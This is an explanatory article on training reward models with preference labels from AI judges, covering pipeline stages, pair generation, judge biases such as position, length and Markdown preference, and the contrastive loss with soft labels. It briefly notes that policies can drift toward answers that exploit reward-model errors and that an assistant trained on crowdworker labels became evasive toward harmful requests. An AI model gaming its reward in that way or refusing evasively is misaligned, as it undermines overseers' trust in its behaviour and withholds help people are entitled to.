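# Training reward models on AI-generated preference labels, and the effect of the model they start from

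## The training pipeline and the points at which a starting model is chosen

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for better answers. Developers use reward models late in a language model's training to improve qualities that no program can check, such as whether advice is useful or a refusal is courteous. The reward model learns to score from many pairs of answers, each labeled with which answer is better. People used to provide these labels, but now another AI model often does. Developers usually copy the reward model's starting weights from an existing language model.

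### Basic terms and a worked example

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards for them. A policy is anything that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats the prompt as the situation, the whole answer as the action, and the language model under training as the policy. Many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others, so each answer gets its own score and the policy doesn't need to plan for later prompts. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

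*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, includes an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One answer recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which the model made up. The other describes the hacking as an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and mentions possible legal trouble. In the paper the second answer is a revision of the first, but with a label marking which is preferred, the two make a preference pair.

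The preferred answer depends on what the labeler is asked. A labeler asked only which answer does what the user wanted would pick the app, while one asked which is less harmful would pick the refusal. Bai and colleagues therefore kept helpfulness comparisons separate from harmlessness comparisons. A hard label records the verdict as 1 or 0, while a soft label records it as a probability, such as 0.9 for the refusal.

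### The stages in order

Training begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train this model to imitate example answers, producing the SFT model. But good examples are expensive to write, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. Liu and colleagues point out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The rest of the pipeline therefore relies on comparisons.

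Next the developers collect pairs of answers. Usually the SFT model answers each prompt twice, sampling tokens with some randomness so that the answers differ. A labeller then marks the better answer in each pair.

The third stage fits the reward model to those labels. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of the text into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers remove that layer and put a "head" in its place that outputs a single number. In its simplest form the score is

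$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, φ(*x*, *y*) the representation that the network computes from both, and η the weights of the new head. For LLaMA 7B, a model with about seven billion weights, φ has 4,096 dimensions. So such a head adds about four thousand new weights, and everything else in the reward model comes from whatever checkpoint (saved set of weights) the developer copied. Training then usually adjusts all the weights, old and new, with a loss that pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. If the labeller chose the refusal in the wifi example, the refusal's score goes up relative to the app's.

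In the last stage the policy, which normally starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy. Pursuing the score alone is risky, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy may drift towards answers that exploit its errors. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the SFT model again. Liu and colleagues write the whole objective as

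$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\tau\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a large τ keeps the policy close to the SFT model even when moving further would earn a higher reward.

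### Replacing the human labeller

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the preference labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) changes only this stage. A language model, called the AI judge, receives the prompt, both answers and an instruction about what to prefer, and its output becomes the label. After that, Bai and colleagues write, the pipeline is "exactly the same as RLHF".

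*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study by Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), estimates that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation. AI labelling also makes the standard of judgement easier to change, because the standard is written in a short instruction. A developer can rewrite the instruction and label the same pairs again, whereas a human annotation campaign would have to start over.

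People still do part of the work. For *Constitutional AI*, they wrote worked examples of the labelling task and the 16 principles that the judge applied. They also supplied all the helpfulness labels, so the first RLAIF reward model was trained on a mix of 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness.

The judge can also score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, with no reward model in between. Lee and colleagues tried this too and called it direct RLAIF. But the judge then has to run on every answer the policy writes, and to save computation they used a much smaller judge than the one that had labelled their pairs. Training a reward model on AI labels is, as they note, a form of distillation, in which a second network learns to reproduce the judge's labels. The reward model can be small and fast even if the judge is large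 and slow. It will also learn the judge's mistakes, which may be more uniform than those of a group of human annotators because the same network labels every pair.

### Four choices of checkpoint

A developer who follows this procedure has to choose four checkpoints: the model that writes the paired answers, the AI judge, the model whose weights the reward model starts from, and the model from which the policy starts. With human labellers, there are three. The four can be the same checkpoint, different checkpoints that share part of their lineage (the chain of parent models and training stages behind a checkpoint), or unrelated models from different companies.

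These relations affect much of the rest of the pipeline, and the argument for a match differs at each point. If the policy's own starting checkpoint writes the pairs, the reward model trains on the kind of answer it will later have to score. Bai and colleagues used one fine-tuned model to write the pairs and to start the policy for this reason, though they only suspect a benefit and expect it mainly in the early phase of reinforcement learning. If the judge is the same model as the policy, it is unclear whether the model can improve by training on its own verdicts or will only grow more like itself. The reward model's starting checkpoint determines what φ already contains, and the reward model has to learn from the preference pairs any distinction that the checkpoint represents poorly.

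Lee and colleagues identify their checkpoints unusually clearly, and their experiments cover several combinations. All the models are from Google's PaLM 2 family, in which L is the large version and XS is the extra-small one.

| Arrangement | Writes the answers | AI judge | Reward model starts from | Policy starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLAIF | Existing public datasets | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS after SFT |
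| Same-size RLAIF (summaries) | Existing public dataset | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS, fine-tuned on summaries |
| Direct RLAIF (helpful dialogue) | The policy, during training | PaLM 2 XS, instruction-tuned | No reward model | The same checkpoint as the judge |

Even in the same-size setup, the judge, the policy and the source of the answers are less closely related than they appear. The judge and the policy come from the same pretrained model but were fine-tuned differently, so Lee and colleagues decline to call the setup strict self-improvement. The answers in the pairs came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had published before PaLM 2 existed, so no PaLM 2 model wrote them.

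### Origins

Learning a reward from comparisons is older than its use on chatbots. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, cite 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues in which people compared recordings of a policy acting in its environment. By 2019 Ziegler and colleagues had put a scoring head on a pretrained language model, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, established the now-standard sequence of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning.

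Anthropic trained an assistant the same way in 2022, on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to be evasive. *Constitutional AI*, published that December, was partly an attempt to fix this by having a model make the harmlessness comparisons using written principles. It did not establish how AI labels compare with human ones when nothing else differs. Lee and colleagues made that comparison in a paper that first appeared in 2023. They trained reward models on the same pairs with either AI or human labels, and human raters liked the resulting policies about equally for summaries and helpful dialogue.

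### Present use by developers

Much reinforcement learning on language models now uses no reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run the tests, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes such rewards as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, because a program gives the same score every time at almost no cost, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose flaws the policy can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. For such tasks, developers have also turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a prompted judge checks one by one before a formula combines the results into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach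 depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

Developers still train separate reward models alongside these methods. The closest recent match to the classic RLAIF recipe is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model, which has R1's architecture plus a scoring head, on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. It trained a second reward model, for safety, on single answers labelled safe or unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate helpfulness and safety reward models, but with human annotators instead of an AI judge. The helpfulness model starts from the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3, and the safety model from the 8-billion-parameter version. The report on *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists deterministic rules, a trained reward model and a critique model, with feedback from both humans and AI.

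Other developers have moved to generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a score or a ranking. The report on NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which these generalise better than scalar reward models and are harder to exploit. NVIDIA trained its own from Qwen3-235B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, on human comparisons and synthetic safety data, so this reward model starts from a model unrelated to the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same Qwen model to compare every pair of answers sampled for a prompt. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the generative reward model compares each answer with a fixed reference, and a prompted judge grades research reports using a rubric. *GLM-5* (2026) also finds generative reward models harder to exploit, but it finds their scores noisier and keeps rules and trained outcome reward models alongside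 them.

For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models altogether. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy grades its own answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains the grading and the answering together. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a small set of human annotations. One network now serves as writer, judge and policy, so there is no separate reward model that needs a starting checkpoint.

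The companies with the strongest closed models disclose less. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists reward modelling as a separate stage between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, mentions both checkable and generative rewards, and says that the model itself assists in these stages. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says that the vast majority of alignment training for the Claude 4 models was standard RLHF data from chats. That proved too narrow once the models began to use tools on their own, and the company has since added documents about its constitution, model answers to difficult questions and more varied training environments. Human comparisons also remain in use, as Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. For the later Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic's public summaries (2026) mention only "substantial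 post-training" towards the constitution, which could describe a pipeline with or without a separate reward model.

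## Producing the comparisons and labelling them with an AI judge

A reward model can learn only the distinctions that its preference pairs contain, so developers first have to decide which answers to pair. Ideally, the two answers resemble what the policy will write during reinforcement learning but differ enough for a judge to tell which is better. These aims conflict because two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good.

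### Choosing the answers

Sampling both answers from the SFT model, as Bai and colleagues did, gives the closest match to the policy but produces worse labels. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to spread a damaging claim about someone and both answers help. The judge, LLaMA-7B, gave a probability of 0.577 that one of them was better, which is barely a preference. About 60% of the labels in the same dataset were even closer to 0.5.

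Answers tend to differ more when they come from many models. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning Llama models into assistants, each prompt goes to four models picked at random from a pool of open and proprietary models. GPT-4o then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average becomes the preferred one, and a random lower-scoring answer becomes the rejected one. The mix for the 8B model has 271,409 pairs, and GPT-4o judged all but about 20,000 of them. For the rest, GPT-4o loosened one constraint in the user's prompt, and the answer to the looser prompt served as the rejected answer to the original.

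Most of these answers come from models other than the policy. When the Tulu developers had the SFT model write one answer in each pair, the finished model scored better than with outside answers alone. But they trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models. They also found that adding new prompts improved the average score, while recombining the same answers to raise the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 did not, which matters to anyone with a fixed labelling budget.

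If one model is clearly better than another, a developer may not need a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) paired answers from the 3B and 1.5B versions of Qwen 2.5 and always marked the 3B model's answer as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. An 8B model trained on them with DPO averaged 63.4 on eleven benchmarks, compared with 63.0 when trained on the Tulu 3 data, whose GPT-4o labels had cost about $10,000. But pairing answers from the 72B Qwen with answers from the 32B or 14B version made the trained model worse. Because the larger model wrote every preferred answer, any of its habits, good or bad, also predicts the label. A reward model could learn to favor those habits, a risk these DPO runs don't address.

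Contrast distillation (RLCD) also needs no judge, but it gets both answers from one model. The developer makes two versions of the prompt that differ by a few words, one describing the assistant's reply as harmless and the other as harmful. The model answers both, and the answer to the "harmless" version automatically counts as preferred. Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two wordings as similar as possible, so that the answers differ in harmlessness and in little else. They describe the method as giving up difficult pairs in exchange for more accurate labels. To see whether the exchange paid off, they trained reward models on both kinds of data and measured held-out accuracy on 2,000 human-labelled pairs:

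| Model that produced the data | Source of the label | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Judge, after two answers to one prompt | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | Opposite prompts | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | Judge, after two answers to one prompt | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | Opposite prompts | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Opposite prompts did better in every row, although 52% and 56% are close to chance. The AI judge's harmlessness labels produced reward models that did worse than chance. Yang and colleagues point out that the human labels may also contain errors, and that the 30B version still produced a policy that behaved reasonably well.

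Much of the benefit of RLCD's original labels came from the weakness of the judge they were compared with. When LLaMA-7B relabelled the RLCD pairs, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. With LLaMA-30B as the judge, that figure fell to 54.6%, and for story outlines GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the new labels 63.6% of the time. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) observes that opposite prompts can also fail because a model may misunderstand the instruction or sample a poor answer, so its method also scores each pair after generating it.

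Current judges are much stronger than LLaMA-30B, which weakens the case for RLCD. RLCD's rejected answers also differ from what a fine-tuned policy would write. One begins "By all means, please do", which such a policy would rarely produce. Training on these pairs therefore gives a reward model few examples of the close comparisons it will have to make. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a strong enough judge, it could be better to make the two answers more similar instead.

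### From two answers to a soft label

Lee and colleagues describe the standard way of getting a probability from a judge. The judge's input ends with the two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so the next token should be one of the two numbers. The labelling program reads the log-probabilities of those two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, ignores every other token, and normalises:

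$$p_1=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

Suppose the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The first answer's share is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. The program then repeats the question with the answers in reverse order, because judges tend to favour one position. This time the same answer, now in second place, gets 0.60. The soft label is the average of the two readings:

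$$\frac{0.80+0.60}{2}=0.70$$

Averaging cancels a steady lean towards one position, but it also hides how much the verdict changed with the order, so both readings are worth storing. Readings of 0.95 and 0.45 also average 0.70, although the judge picked a different winner in each order. A judge that always gave 0.90 to whichever answer came first would label every pair 0.50, which is unbiased but doesn't show which answer is better.

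Some judges return only a written verdict. For these, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking in both orders and, if the verdict flips, either recording a tie or sending the pair to a person. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the tie rule on five judges from 2024 and 2025. It slightly raised agreement with people on ordinary chat comparisons. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, it lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, because it discarded correct verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, when a judge provides them, keeps whatever preference remains.

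A judge can also write out its reasoning before it chooses. Lee and colleagues asked the judge for an explanation, then appended it to the prompt and read the two token probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that the written reasoning usually states which answer is better, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 even in doubtful cases, and the soft label is effectively a hard one. They limited these probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, which gave better behaviour after training than a range of 0.20 to 0.80 or no limit. Without written reasoning, they found the judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated at 0.70 were the better ones about 70% of the time.

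The instruction can vary from pair to pair. Bai and colleagues drew one of their 16 principles at random for each label. Under one principle, the judge must pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it must pick the less harmful answer but avoid one that is too preachy. Each label then depends on the wording of one principle, but the effects of wording partly average out across the dataset. Bai and colleagues judged the resulting reward-model scores notably more robust than those from a single principle, though they give no figures. Each of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons used a different prompt. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

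### The PaLM 2 labelling experiments

Lee and colleagues tested how the prompt and the judge's size affect the labels, using models that are now several generations old. They took 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each of three tasks and counted how often PaLM 2 L chose the same answer as the human annotator:

| Prompt given to the judge | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
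| Short instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instruction, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short instruction, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instruction, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

No prompt was best for all three tasks, and the gain over the plainest prompt was always under three percentage points. Reasoning helped on every task when the instruction was short. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. They lowered agreement on summaries, to 69.8% with eight examples. Lee and colleagues suspect that the judge already understood what makes a good summary and that the examples distracted it.

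The judge's 78% is slightly above the rate at which human labellers agreed with one another, which the researchers who collected the summary data had estimated at 73 to 77%. However, Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence. If the human estimate covers the whole dataset, the comparison overstates how well the judge performs relative to human labellers.

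The judge's size mattered far more than the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. They measured position bias as the share of pairs for which it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels on summaries | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
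| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

The models also differed in which position they favoured. In those cases the large model nearly always chose the first answer, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the second. A correction for one judge may therefore be wrong for another from the same family, but showing the judge the answers in both orders works for either.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 prices, with each pair judged in both orders, and that a human label cost $0.67. At those rates, the harmlessness labels for *Constitutional AI* would have cost about $11,000 from a model and $122,000 from people. The human figure excludes the cost of training annotators. AI labels have since become much cheaper. Soumik paid about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash, including both orders and written reasoning.

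### Agreement between recent judges and people

Recent figures for agreement between AI judges and humans range from below 60% to 90%. Much of the variation comes from the task and from how the researchers combined human opinions. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the majority of three annotators on 81.3% of 400 pairs of answers in dialogue for dementia carers. The difference between the judge's scores for the two answers also tracked which one the annotators preferred, which is some reason to trust soft labels.

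In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), the judge had to pick the more persuasive argument. It matched the human majority 72% of the time, while on average about 65% of the annotators sided with that majority, a lead of about seven points for the judge. This is a fairer comparison than the 16-point gap between the judge's 72% and the 56% rate at which any two people agreed, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's vote.

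Combining human votes into a single label can also hide an AI judge's failings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), whose tests include code summaries and commit messages, finds that when raters disagree, judges compared with the pooled label often appear to match or surpass people. On such pairs, the pooled label is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

Many human disagreements are about whether either answer is better. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. A judge that has to choose 1 or 2 can't report a tie, so its labels for pairs that people find equal should be near 0.50, and a confident label on such a pair is a warning sign.

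Replacing the judge with a larger or newer one does not reliably make its labels more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 judges from 1.7B to 32B. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 68%, with most of the gain between 1.7B and 4B. On PandaLM, a set of broader everyday comparisons, the smallest judge scored 78% and the largest 77%. Four successive releases of MiniMax M2, another company's model, showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. The best judge on LLMBar reached 90%, but a different judge was best on each of the other two sets of pairs. A developer would do better to test candidate judges on the prompts to be labelled than to rely on a general ranking.

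The choice of judge may matter less when all the candidates are strong. The Tulu developers had five judges, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, label the same 10,000 prompts, and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. The models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

AI labels can look cleaner than they are. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran five preference datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags probable labelling errors. It flagged 6% of UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, compared with 39% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 48% of SHP and under 4% of HelpSteer, which all have human labels. But Cleanlab looks for labels that are inconsistent with the others, so it would miss most of the mistakes made by a judge that always favoured the longer answer.

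### Biases of AI judges

Position bias has shrunk since PaLM 2, but verdicts still depend on the order in which the judge sees the answers. Soumik gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no preference for either position. Yet when a win required the same verdict in both orders, about a third of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons ended as ties. Yang, Hou and Yang found that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 judge and 12 to 15% from the MiniMax models. So a judge may have no overall preference for a position and still give verdicts that depend on the order when two answers are close.

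Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. He wrote the same content once in plain prose and once in Markdown, with headings and bullet points, and subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for Markdown. A neutral judge would score 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. People might also find Markdown easier to read, so two annotators judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap is wide. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to give higher scores to responses with Markdown formatting.

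Length bias varies in size and direction from judge to judge. When Soumik padded an answer without adding new facts, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the padded version (by 0.24 to 0.44 on the same scale), GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. Even so, all five usually recognised a complete answer when the other was missing its ending.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists twelve types of bias, some of which concern familiarity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text that is predictable to them, which may partly explain why they favour answers from related models. It also cites several studies in which judges gave lower scores to text in languages with little training data.

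Polling more judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Yang, Hou and Yang ran the smallest Qwen3 judge on the same LLMBar questions one, three and five times, and the majority verdict was correct 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. Mixing different models also gained less than it would have if their errors had been independent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, a vote among eight judges did worse than a single 8B judge trained on human preferences. Lee and colleagues lost accuracy by averaging over 16 randomly sampled explanations, which lowered agreement from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

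### Checks before labelling at scale

Because each label costs only a tenth of a cent, a mistake in the judging prompt can affect hundreds of thousands of pairs before anyone notices. Checking a few hundred pairs is enough to catch most of the problems above.

1. Have at least three people label the sample, with ties allowed. Compute the judge's agreement separately for pairs on which they were unanimous and pairs that divided them, and compare it with how well one person predicts the others.
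2. Judge each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also recommends repeating the same question in the same order, which shows how much of the instability is plain randomness.
3. Pad some answers with filler and reformat others in Markdown, then see how many verdicts change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* counts only pairs that the judge originally got right, so that ordinary mistakes don't pass for bias.
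4. Look separately at pairs in which the better-looking answer is the less correct one. *DSArena* (2026), a benchmark of data-science reports, singles out such cases to compare human and AI votes, since overall agreement can hide them.
5. Group the soft labels by value. If people choose the first answer in only 55% of the pairs labelled around 0.80, the judge is overconfident.
6. Count the replies that the program couldn't read and find out what it did with them. In one experiment by Yang, Hou and Yang, unreadable first-round replies counted as votes for answer A, and without a record of how often this happened they couldn't interpret the result.

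Some failures have simple remedies. Soumik recommends removing formatting differences before judging. Asking for written reasoning also reduced the preference for Markdown in the two judges for which he gives figures (from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4). Where a correct answer exists, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests showing it to the judge, so that the verdict depends less on how plausible an answer sounds. Length bias is harder to fix. The same paper proposes cutting the longer answer to the length of the shorter one plus 20%, but that could remove the part that made it better. None of Soumik's strategies reduced length bias in every judge, so a developer whose judge favours padded answers may have to pair answers of similar length from the start.

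## Fitting the reward model with a contrastive loss

A preference pair records which of two answers is better but doesn't score either one. To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The formula gives each competitor a positive strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A competitor with strength 3 therefore has a three in four chance of beating one with strength 1.

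### From comparisons to scores

A network's output can be negative, so developers set the strength of an answer to e^r, where r is the score. The probability that the first answer wins is then

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma(d),\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the sigmoid function, which turns the score gap d into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

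When the label marks the first answer as better, training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(d)$$

This is the pairwise contrastive loss. It equals 0.69 when the two scores are the same, 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Minimising its average over the dataset finds the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. Some papers write the loss equivalently as log(1 + e^(−d)).

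The program runs the network on each answer separately and reads the score at the token that marks the end of the text. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation pipeline and also looked at the outputs at earlier tokens. These were almost always negative. In one summary, most were between −7 and −2, while the output at the end token was 0.65. So if an answer breaks off before its end token, or the program reads the wrong position, the score is an output that was never trained on the labels.

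The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of zero therefore has no inherent meaning, and a 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a 1 on another. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the zero point by convention or using the scores only to rank answers. Zhong and colleagues cite a method that adds absolute rewards to the comparison, which helps if a developer needs a threshold for acceptable answers. The zero point doesn't affect reinforcement learning, because adding a constant changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. The scale does matter, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient τ.

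The gradient of the loss, which determines how training changes the weights, is simple. With q as the label (1 if the first answer is better, 0 if the second is) and the linear head described earlier,

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial d}=\sigma(d)-q,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\eta}=\big(\sigma(d)-q\big)\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

The first factor is the predicted probability minus the label. The second is the difference between the two answers' representations, so whatever the answers have in common does not change the head's weights. If both answers in a pair are equally polite, that pair gives no information about politeness.

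The first factor also determines which pairs have the most influence. If the model scores the first answer 3 points above the second and the label agrees, the factor is −0.05. If the label disagrees, it is 0.95, about twenty times as large in magnitude. Late in training, the largest updates therefore come from pairs where the model's scores strongly disagree with the label. Some of these are hard cases that the model should learn, but others are labelling mistakes.

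### Soft labels and distillation

A soft label needs only a small extension. The loss becomes the cross-entropy, a weighted average of the losses for the two possible verdicts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

The gradient is still σ(d) − q, but q can now lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It reaches zero when the predicted probability equals the label, at a gap of

$$d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

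For the label of 0.70 from the earlier example, which averaged the judge's readings in both orders, the gap is 0.85.

| Label for the first answer | Score gap that fits it exactly |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 1 (hard label) | No finite gap |

With a hard label, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss further, so the scores keep moving apart until training ends or a conflicting pair stops them. With a label of 0.70, the gradient reverses once the gap exceeds 0.85 and pulls the scores back together.

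*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains in its account of preference learning that the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the label's distribution and the model's prediction, plus a constant that depends only on the label. Training on soft labels is therefore a form of distillation, in which the reward model learns to reproduce the judge's probabilities, including how confident the judge was. The constant is the lowest loss the model can reach. For a pair labelled 0.70, this minimum is 0.61, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that has learned nothing. A developer who uses soft labels should compare the loss with this minimum, averaged over the dataset, rather than with zero.

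Unlike the judge, which compares two answers directly, the reward model scores each answer separately. Its preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so its preferences can't be circular. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.70, the best fit gives all three the same score. Even verdicts that aren't circular can be impossible to match exactly. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.70 each, a reward model that matches both has two score gaps of 0.85, which add up, so it must predict that A beats C with probability 0.84. A judge that compared A with C directly might have given 0.75.

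Lee and colleagues found that better labels don't always produce a more accurate reward model. For summaries, labels made with a detailed instruction and written reasoning agreed with people slightly more often than labels made with a short instruction alone. But the reward model trained on the labels with reasoning reached 74.2% accuracy on held-out human preferences, compared with 77.9% for the one trained on the short-instruction labels. One possible reason is that reasoning pushes a judge's probabilities towards 0 and 1, which gives the reward model less information about which pairs are close. The experiment can't confirm this, because the instructions also differed in detail. After reinforcement learning, though, the policy trained with the reasoning-based labels was better.

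### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

The clearest support for soft labels comes from Bai and colleagues, who got "much better results" with them than with hard labels when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. They attribute this to the judge's good calibration. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its labels were overconfident. Recovering real soft labels would have required sampling several explanations per pair, so they instead clamped the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60. They describe the gains from soft labels and clamping only in words, so the size of those gains is unclear.

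This range allows a fitted score gap of up to 0.41, while the less successful range of 0.20 to 0.80 allows up to 1.39. The difference has a large effect on the policy that maximises the reinforcement learning objective. That policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/τ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one answer scores d higher than another, its odds against that answer are therefore multiplied by e^(d/τ). With τ = 0.2, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 8, and a gap of 1.39 by about 1,000. When an overconfident judge gives a label of 0.99, the fitted gap is 4.60, which multiplies the odds by almost ten billion and overwhelms the KL penalty.

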